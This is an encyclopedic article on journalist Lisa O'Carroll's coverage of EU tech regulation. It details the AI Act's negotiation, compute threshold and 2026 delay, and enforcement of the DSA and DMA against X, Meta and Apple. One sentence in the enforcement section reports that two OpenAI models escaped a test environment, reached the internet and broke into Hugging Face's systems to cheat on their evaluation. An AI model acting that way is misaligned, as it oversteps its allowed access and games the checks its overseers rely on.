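# Lisa O'Carroll's Guardian reporting on the EU AI Act and Brussels tech regulation

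## Lisa O'Carroll's career and the laws on her Brussels beat

Lisa O'Carroll is an Irish journalist at The Guardian. She reported from Brussels while the European Union negotiated and adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for artificial intelligence systems and models according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. Her beat also included two slightly older laws: the Digital Services Act (DSA), on how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on the market conduct of the largest platforms. This account of her reporting relies on independent works that cite or discuss it, not on her Guardian articles.

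### From media news to Brexit

O'Carroll worked in media journalism before covering European affairs. Press Gazette, the trade magazine of British journalism, credits her with guiding MediaGuardian, the Guardian's website for media news, through its first five years. The credit appears in the magazine's announcement of her successor, Steve Busfield, which dates from some time after January 2004. She may not have been in charge at the launch, since *Janine Gibson named new editor of Guardian.co.uk*, an item on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, gives Gibson as MediaGuardian's launch editor.

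O'Carroll was writing about Brexit by the spring of 2017. Her author page in a Cardiff University catalogue of European publications, European Sources Online's *O'Carroll, Lisa*, lists two entries from those months. One, written with Anushka Asthana, is about the bill that allowed the British government to start the process of leaving the EU. The other is about a union's warning that Brexit could wipe out Welsh farming. By April 2019 she was Brexit correspondent, according to the programme note RNZ's *Lisa O'Carroll* (2019), when New Zealand's public radio interviewed her about the latest events at Westminster. The broadcaster's archive page, RNZ's *Lisa O'carroll*, adds "senior reporter" to her title for a later interview, after MPs had used a Saturday sitting to delay Boris Johnson's withdrawal deal.

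In early 2023, while still Brexit correspondent, she spoke on a panel at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, about a book by Stefaan De Rynck, a former aide to the EU's chief Brexit negotiator. She said she was not in the lobby, the group of political reporters accredited at Westminster, and generally covered the impact of Brexit outside it. As a former media correspondent, she was frustrated by how much Westminster set the story. She gave the example of the rights of EU citizens living in Britain. By her account, the EU had first drafted an offer to preserve all of those rights, though the EU side then argued about whether it had made any such offer. Theresa May, the prime minister, travelled to Brussels with the Westminster press and proposed something narrower, which British headlines presented as generous.

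Her other complaint was that the Northern Ireland protocol, the part of the withdrawal treaty meant to avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland, had "no mothering" after it was signed. The joint bodies in charge of it published minutes but did not face the public, and Northern Ireland's own party leaders had no agency in it. She was speaking about Brexit, but the history of the AI Act also includes a gap between agreeing a rule and making it work.

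By August 2026 O'Carroll was a senior staff correspondent writing about international trade, post-Brexit EU affairs and Anglo-Irish affairs. That description comes from Bridgehead Communications' directory entry *Lisa O’Carroll*, which repeats The Guardian's own. Neither the entry nor the Chatham House transcript gives dates for her Brussels posting.

### What a Brussels correspondent covers

The Guardian has had several reporters covering Europe at once. Jennifer Rankin has been a Brussels correspondent since January 2016, according to *Jennifer Rankin*, her speaker biography at Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute. Daniel Boffey joined her as bureau chief a year later. Cox (2016), in *Daniel Boffey appointed Guardian’s Brussels bureau chief*, quotes Boffey as expecting to report on the "changing nature of European politics, culture and society", with the Brexit talks in the foreground.

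That is a very wide brief. Topics at one European Commission press briefing in 2024 included the Polish-Ukrainian border, exemptions for farmers from the rules on fallow land, trade with the United States, new economic governance rules, the rule of law in Italy and sanctions over the war in Ukraine. Most days, a reporter for a general newspaper has to decide which of these subjects would interest its readers, and then make them intelligible. Tony Connelly, Europe editor of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, told a 2020 event covered by Silicon Republic that much of the job is "explaining the news as well as reporting it", because the material is so technical. He also recalled that his first five or six years in Brussels were good because no single story had taken over. The financial crisis, terrorism, the refugee crisis and Brexit followed. A technical bill has to compete with such stories for space,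 and probably gets most of its coverage when something dramatic happens, such as an all-night deal or a public threat from a company.

Specialist outlets divide the same territory into much narrower beats. At Politico Europe, which covers EU policy and politics, Lili Bayer reported on the budget, then on transparency, lobbying and the rule of law, and later on NATO and central Europe, according to *Bayer swaps Politico for The Guardian* (Ahmed, 2023). At The Guardian she took on news across the whole continent. One issue of the daily bulletin Agence Europe has separate items on €902 million of German state aid for a battery plant and on a plan to rebuild eel stocks in the Mediterranean. MLex, which reports on regulation, has 30 journalists in Brussels and London under one managing editor, according to Delphi Forum's *Kait Bolongaro*. In October 2025, Contexte (2025) announced an English-language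 service covering only EU public affairs.

With numbers like these, a specialist newsroom can follow a single bill through every committee amendment, for readers who lobby on it or will have to comply with it. A general correspondent usually covers the bill at its turning points, and must first explain what it is and who votes on it.

### How the EU makes a law

Nearly every EU law starts with the Commission, which proposes and enforces laws. National leaders can ask it to act. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page, in October 2020 they invited the Commission to provide, among other things, a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021.

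The Council and the Parliament can then rewrite the draft. In the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, national officials work through the text line by line until enough governments can support a common position. For most laws, that takes at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In the directly elected Parliament, a committee under a lead member (the rapporteur) drafts amendments before the full chamber votes. The Council settled its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023.

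The two positions never match completely, so the bodies send negotiators to a trilogue, a meeting or more often a series of meetings where Parliament and Council agree on one text with the Commission present. The EU treaties allow up to three readings of a bill, but most laws pass at the first because the bargaining has already happened in the trilogue. Trilogues are closed to the public, so reporters depend on leaked drafts, what negotiators tell them in the corridor and the press conference at the end. The final trilogue on the AI Act ended on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks.

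A trilogue produces a provisional agreement, which is not binding. Lawyers and translators go over the text, and then Parliament and the Council each vote on it. The Council held its final vote on the AI Act on 21 May 2024. These votes rarely bring surprises, but they record the level of support. In June 2026, Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to amend the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council approved the amendments on 29 June.

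The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it required almost nothing on that day because its duties apply in stages. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2025. The general date for the rest is 2 August 2026, but high-risk systems have a later timetable. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, under the 2026 amendment the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into other products from 2 August 2028. Staging gives companies and regulators time to prepare, and gives opponents of a duty time to campaign against it before it applies.

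### The AI Act's four tiers

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | A ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Checks before sale and continuing duties afterwards |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | A duty to let people know they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No extra duties |

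The tier depends mostly on what a system is for, not on the technology inside it. For example, the Act does not restrict the face scan that unlocks a phone, according to a European Commission guide, but it bars police from using facial recognition to identify people live in public places. Member states may pass laws allowing this in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person or the threat of a terrorist attack, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Police may run a suspect's face through footage they already hold, again with authorisation. The Commission worries about live scanning partly because even a 0.1 per cent error rate could wrongly flag about a hundred people a day in a station with 100,000 daily passengers.

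The eight bans in the 2024 AI Act have applied since February 2025, including those on emotion recognition in workplaces and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The 2026 amendment added a ninth ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Most of the Act's detail concerns the high-risk tier. Before a bank can buy the CV-sorting tool, for example, the tool's developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The developer must also enter the tool in a public EU database, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after any substantial change. The bank, a "deployer", has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent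 person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that the system plays a part in decisions about them. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation if the decision has legal effects.

General-purpose AI models fit none of the four tiers because one model can have many uses. In 2023 negotiators called them foundation models and argued over them until the last days of the talks. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material, and most must also document how the model works. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. They could, for instance, escape human control or help someone carry out a biological attack. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. This measure is crude,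 and the Commission can change the threshold, exempt a model above it or designate one below it. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. A large company that uses a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent. The Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

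### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The DSA governs how platforms handle what their users post. A platform must give people a way to report illegal content, tell users why it has removed or restricted their posts, and let them contest the decision. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties. They must assess each year the risks their services create, for example to elections or to children, take steps to reduce them, and give researchers access to data. The Commission supervises these services itself and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Its announcements are not easy to read. When it opened a case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram, the notice in the European Commission's *Daily News 30 / 04 / 2024* (2024) listed, by article and paragraph number, thirteen provisions that the company might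 have breached, and added that opening proceedings did not prejudge the outcome. The questions at issue were fairly plain, such as whether users could easily report illegal posts and whether Meta had dealt properly with the risks of its services.

The DMA deals with market power, and it applies to far fewer companies. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if it runs an important service between businesses and their customers, such as an app store, a search engine or a messaging app. A company usually qualifies if it has €7.5 billion of yearly turnover in the EU or a market value of €75 billion, together with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year. The DMA sets rules for gatekeepers in advance, whereas ordinary competition law works case by case, often years after the harm. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above a rival's in search results, or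 combine personal data from different services without consent, and they must let users install apps from outside their own store. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeat offences. In September 2023 the Commission named the first six gatekeepers, which were the American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

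## How the AI Act was negotiated and adopted, 2023 to 2024

Independent works on the making of the AI Act do not appear to credit O'Carroll with any particular report or finding about it. For example, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites a Guardian article by two of her colleagues but none by her. Lawyers' notes, the Brussels trade press and the files of campaign groups document the negotiation well.

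### Foundation models enter the bill

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had nothing on foundation models, the earlier name for general-purpose AI models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm's account of the talks, describes how they entered the text. The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the country holding it drafts compromises for the other governments. In late 2021, Slovenia added an article that largely excluded general-purpose AI, with duties arising only when someone put it to a use the Act already covered. France, which held the presidency next, proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency then wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements.

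OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament had yet to vote, and it was the first of the two to take the new systems fully into account. Its position of 14 June 2023 added the term "foundation model" to the bill and imposed duties on every provider of such models, regardless of how customers used them.

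That broke with the original design, in which duties depended on what a system was for. The reasoning, which Gstrein and colleagues take from Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was that some faults are best caught early. If a model handles certain languages badly, its developer can work on the problem during training, before it affects products built on the model.

For a while after a trilogue on 24 October 2023, Parliament and the Council seemed near a deal with two tiers, in which only the most powerful models would carry the stricter duties. Parliament dropped its proposal for uniform rules. On 5 November Spain, which then held the Council presidency, presented a draft that required all providers to document what their models could and could not do and to show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them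 in an EU database, assess systemic risks and face audits. The two sides still disagreed about who should decide which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, but Parliament thought the choice too important to delegate and wanted it made in the Act.

### The breakdown of November 2023

On 9 November the talks broke down at a meeting of the Council's working group on telecommunications, a technical committee. Some governments, led by Germany, France and Italy, now objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three countries have almost half the EU's population. Four or more states can block a law if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population, so the three needed only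 one ally.

The three governments circulated their alternative on Saturday 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act. Companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, listing the models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", which seems to mean that companies would have to follow the code. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches.

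The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept the tiers, and asked every provider for a "model card" describing how its model works. Models with systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would face extra monitoring. The text made the codes of practice voluntary and mentioned no sanctions for ignoring them.

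Negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only in addition to basic duties for all models and binding rules for those with systemic risk, covering cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The last planned trilogue was nine days away. Belgium would take over the presidency in January and European elections were due in June, so a failure in December could have left the bill to a new Parliament and a new Commission.

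The trilogue opened with a 22-hour session, but negotiators reached a tentative compromise on foundation models early on, according to Michigan Public's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023), an Associated Press story. Parliament kept binding duties in the Act. Every provider had basic duties on documentation, copyright and training material, and providers of models with systemic risk had heavier ones, which in the December deal included reporting the models' energy efficiency. The code of practice remained as a way to show compliance, no longer as a substitute for the law.

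Providers of ordinary models have few basic duties. They have to describe their models but don't have to reduce the risks those models create. *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, describes this omission as a serious weakness.

### For and against self-regulation

The three governments mainly argued that the danger lies in how people use AI. For example, a model can't be used to reject job applicants until someone builds it into a hiring tool, and the Act already had strict rules for hiring tools. On this view, separate duties for models were "regulation within regulation" and undermined the idea of matching rules to risks.

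The other argument was commercial. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha feared that heavy rules would put them at a great disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. American companies were already well ahead in computing power, money, data and staff. But Aleph Alpha had recently obtained a $500 million funding commitment, which offered some prospect of catching up, and the companies argued that this was the worst time to slow them down.

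Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under the governments' approach, the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. A flaw in a model can pass into every product built on it, and Verfassungsblog points out that downstream companies often lack the information, money or skill to fix it. A bank that buys a CV-sorting tool built on someone else's model, for example, cannot inspect the training data. On this point the critics seem to have had the better case, at least for documentation, which the model's developer can write once for all its customers.

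The commercial argument also had a weakness, because the strict tier, as it stood by late October, would have applied mainly to the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could expect the lighter duties unless they caught up with the leaders, as they planned to do.

Voss rejected the three governments' paper outright. He wrote that even a minimum standard for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others, which was exactly what Parliament was asking for. If he was right, the dispute was mainly about whether companies' obligations should be enforceable. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims that regulation would stifle innovation. Europe's creative industries wanted rules so they could find out whose work the models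 had been trained on. Six technology and industry associations asked for "co-regulation" and opposed new copyright requirements.

### The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Much of the detailed evidence comes from campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group critical of corporate lobbying in the EU, drew on research by the French Observatoire des Multinationales and the German LobbyControl. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department. President Emmanuel Macron also hosted Mistral and another start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard an announcement based on it from the top of the state the next week.

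Mistral's best-connected lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until 2022. While still minister that year, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues. The group does not identify any contact that broke this rule.

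Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's August retreat, where he met the entire government. LobbyControl obtained the company's lobbying papers, which argued for regulating the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves. The German government took the same position that autumn.

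The companies clearly had access, and the government's case closely matched the company's. It is harder to say how far the companies changed anyone's mind. An internal memo of April 2023 shows that Germany's economy ministry was already looking for ways to make itself visible in AI because of the media coverage, so the government may not have needed much persuading to defend a national champion.

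The order of events also complicates the campaigners' account that the start-ups "tipped the scales". Parliament dropped its uniform duties in October, before the revolt of 9 November, and the December deal looks much like the Spanish draft of 5 November without the audits. The lobbying had begun in the summer and may have helped persuade Parliament to drop the duties, but the three governments did not get the self-regulation they asked for in November. The companies were still content with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line".

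Open-source models are the clearest case of a request that succeeded. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of AI rules in the EU, China and the United States, describes "overt lobbying" by Macron for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral, and notes that LAION, a German non-profit, also pressed for open source. Under the final text, a provider that publishes a model's parameters and design under a free licence is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training material. There are decent reasons for the exemption, since open models help small companies compete and let researchers study how they work. Verfassungsblog raises the concern that large companies will call models open mainly to collect free labour from volunteers. It also argues that the exemption takes too little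 account of the risk that people could misuse powerful models, for example to spread disinformation, and of the case for being able to forbid the open release of certain models.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was to invest €15 million. The deal was awkward for Mistral because it had used European independence as an argument. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had followed the Act closely, asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the talks, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The evidence for this suspicion was circumstantial. People involved in the talks had noticed that the American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making much the same case.

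### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under the December deal, the test for systemic risk is in principle whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act also presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. The two sides had argued in the autumn over who would set this threshold. They settled it by writing the number into the Act, as Parliament wanted, and letting the Commission amend it.

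Engineers can estimate the figure before training begins. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), a typical language model needs about two operations per parameter, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust those parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

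Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is below the line. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same text comes out above it:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the presumption applies from about 111 billion parameters. It depends on the amount of training data as well as size, so it would also apply to the 70-billion-parameter model if that model were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

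In early 2024 very few models were near the threshold. Verfassungsblog put OpenAI's GPT-4 at around 10^25 operations and guessed that fewer than a handful of models would qualify, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4. Verfassungsblog objected that the test is based on technical specifications when it should be based on effects on society. A model just below the threshold could have far more users than one above it, and do more harm. The defence of the threshold is mostly practical, because a developer can work out in advance whether a model will meet it, whereas social impact appears only after release. A fixed number also becomes outdated quickly, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

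### Live facial recognition

Police use of live facial recognition was the hardest subject of the December talks. Parliament objected on privacy grounds and wanted a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places, meaning systems that recognise people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The governments wanted their police to be able to use the technology against serious crimes, such as terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children.

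Negotiators began a second round on the morning of Friday 8 December, and just before midnight Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced a deal, which is officially dated the 9th. The ban on live recognition by police survived with exceptions, which Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* (2023) lists as the search for victims of human trafficking, the prevention of terrorist attacks and the arrest of people suspected of certain violent crimes.

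Human rights groups were dismayed. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International argued that no safeguards can prevent the harm facial recognition does, and cited Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories. None of those places has the Act's system of prior authorisation, so the evidence may not apply fully to the EU, but it is relevant to what police do with the technology once they have it. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition".

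That is fair if the deal is compared with Parliament's draft, from which it was plainly a retreat. But before the Act, the EU had no specific ban on police scanning a crowd, and a member state must now pass its own law before its police can use an exception. Jakubowska herself granted that "some human rights safeguards have been won". The exceptions still give any government that wants such a law a list of purposes to put in it.

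A later investigation suggests that the governments' campaign went well beyond live scanning. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, used internal documents to show that governments lobbied for freedom to use AI in public spaces, at borders and in predictive policing. They warn that the resulting exemptions would let authorities watch refugees in border zones in real time, or use facial recognition on people because of their suspected political or religious views. This warning is about what the exemptions allow and isn't evidence that police were already doing these things.

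### The votes of 2024

After the political deal in December, officials spent several more weeks on the text, and some of its compromises became clear only then. One was a filter that lets a provider decide that its product is not high-risk after all, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The provider must enter the product in a public database, and the authorities can overrule the decision if they have enough staff to check it. Another compromise limited Parliament's plan for organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. In the final text this duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of the systems for credit scoring and some insurance, but not to most private companies.

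Some still feared that Germany, France and Italy would block the AI Act. That fear ended on 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of the 27 member states approved the text, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

That is a large majority for a law that many members probably had little time to study in detail. Gstrein and colleagues describe the autumn talks as very stressful, with negotiators making major compromises in a hurry, and worry about how much the Act leaves for the Commission and its AI Office to interpret. They compare it with the EU's phasing-out of old-fashioned light bulbs between 2009 and 2013. Elected legislators had set only broad guidelines, and the public backlash came when people discovered that "the Commission" was taking their bulbs away. The AI Act has some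 protection against this because Parliament and the Council can revoke the powers they have delegated.

After Parliament's vote, lawyers corrected the text, and the Council approved it on 21 May 2024. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

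## Delay, enforcement and US pressure from 2025

Independent works do not appear to credit O'Carroll with any particular report or finding on these later disputes either. The first was over the AI Act's timetable. In early 2025 the Act was in force, but most of its duties did not yet apply, and companies were asking for more time.

### The campaign to stop the clock

The best argument for a delay was that the technical standards might not be ready in time. The Act sets its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies turn these into tests that an engineer can carry out. A developer who follows the standards can presume that its product complies. In April 2025 Euronews reported that the standards bodies had warned of delays and that CEN-CENELEC, which was preparing the standards, expected to finish in 2026. The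 duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The developer of a CV-sorting tool might therefore have had a few weeks to apply the standards, or might have had to comply before they were finished.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's timetable for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. Euronews connected their call with worries about how little time companies would have to comply with the voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code a week later, about three weeks before the duties for those models began. Mistral's signature is a little surprising, since its chief executive had been content with the final Act the year before.

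Opponents of a pause, many of them consumer and digital rights groups, replied that it would leave people unprotected and penalise companies that had prepared on time. The Commission also refused at first. The day after the letter, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause or grace period.

The two sides were partly talking about different rules. Late standards were a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but they had little to do with the duties for general-purpose models, which mostly required providers to write documentation and a copyright policy. The general-purpose duties began on schedule in August 2025.

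### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission changed its mind and proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the digital omnibus, a package that also covered data protection law. According to Jahangir's *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (2025), the Commission argued that the laws needed updating to work in practice, while civil society organisations saw a historic rollback.

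The Commission proposed tying the delay to the readiness of standards and other aids. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would start six months after it confirmed that these were ready, and those for systems built into other products after twelve months. If the standards were still late, the duties would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Companies could not have known their deadline until the Commission announced it. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and fixed the two final dates instead, so the delay is the longest that the Commission's plan allowed, even if the standards are ready much sooner.

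Parliament and the Council approved the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in June 2026. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing platforms' effects on fundamental rights, gives the regulation's date as 8 July in its references. The amendment changed the timetable less than a month before the old deadline.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
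| Duties for high-risk systems built into other products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
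| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Stand-alone systems got sixteen extra months, and systems built into products got twelve. Job applicants screened by the CV-sorting tool will therefore wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's safeguards on data quality and human oversight. Some may wait longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its developer changes the design significantly. The delay also gives more systems time to qualify for this exemption.

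Some changes did not favour companies. The Commission had proposed a longer grace period for marking AI-generated content, but the legislators shortened it and added the ban on nudification apps.

The rest of the amendment mostly concerns who applies which rules. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendment clarifies that the Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

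Machinery leaves the direct scope of the Act, and the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the EU's machinery law. For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, the Commission may limit the Act where the law for that product already has similar requirements. This could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it could also weaken protection, depending on how similar the Commission decides the two sets of requirements must be.

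### Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models

The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching their duties during the first year those duties applied. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request access to it for that purpose. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

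According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began. The week before, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. They had used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks, including loss of control.

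On 1 September the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 providers. Regnier said they mostly concerned safety and copyright (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). The evaluation unit has roughly one member for each of these companies. Other parts of the AI Office can read the replies on copyright, and a questionnaire moves much of the work to the companies. Testing frontier models would leave more of the work to the unit, which would probably have to choose a few models and rely on the providers' own reports for the rest.

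The Commission insists that the law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face massive fines and even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). That describes the Commission's powers accurately, but for the law to work, companies also have to believe that the Commission would find a breach and act on it.

### The X case under the Digital Services Act

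The Commission has more experience of enforcement with platforms. It opened formal proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first fine under the DSA. The decision found three breaches:

- X sold its blue checkmark, which used to mean that an account was authentic, without meaningfully verifying who held the account. The Commission treated this as deceptive design and fined X €45 million for it.
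- The public archive of advertisements on X lacked basic information, such as who had paid for an advertisement, and was slow to use. The fine for this was €35 million.
- X put unnecessary barriers in the way of researchers who wanted access to public data, which cost it another €40 million.

The Commission based the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of X's breaches, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X also had to submit a plan for its advertising archive and for researchers' access. A board of national regulators then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission another month to decide, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission could impose periodic penalties if X did not comply.

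The decision led X to relabel its paying "verified" users in the EU as "premium" in May 2026. Tech Policy Press explains that a company can defer paying a fine until its appeals are over by providing a financial guarantee. The same article criticises the Commission for not publishing the decision even after it had come out in the United States. One reason the Commission gave was that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate, even though the Commission can fine them.

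X, its parent companies and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. On 24 September the US government applied to join two of the cases on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes them as the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the court. The department objects that the Commission acted beyond its territory, disregarded the corporate structure to hold Musk personally liable, and drew in American companies of his that are unrelated to X.

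The first objection looks weak as applied to X itself, since X serves users in the EU and runs its European business through an Irish subsidiary, which the Commission also fined. EU competition law has long held parent companies liable for subsidiaries they control. Holding an individual shareholder liable is less familiar, and the court's ruling could affect other technology companies with a dominant owner.

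Other DSA cases have also been slow. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) appeared more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its case against Meta.

### The Apple case under the Digital Markets Act

The Commission opened an investigation into Apple's App Store on 25 March 2024. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere and send them there to buy. A music service, for example, should be able to link from its iPhone app to a subscription on its own website, where Apple takes no commission. The Commission found that Apple's terms prevented developers from doing this freely. It announced a preliminary finding in June 2024 and fined Apple €500 million on 23 April 2025. On the same day it fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or let the company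 combine their personal data for advertising.

Apple had 60 days to comply or face further penalties. It changed its terms for European developers in June 2025 and appealed to the General Court in July, arguing that the decision went far beyond what the law required.

The Apple case took thirteen months, against nearly two years for X. Apple's fine was larger than X's but still less than 0.2 per cent of its yearly turnover, and the DMA allows up to 10 per cent. Some caution is normal in the first decisions under a new law, because the courts may overturn a disproportionate fine. In June 2026 the Commission took the view that the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft should also be gatekeepers, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026).

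### The American objections

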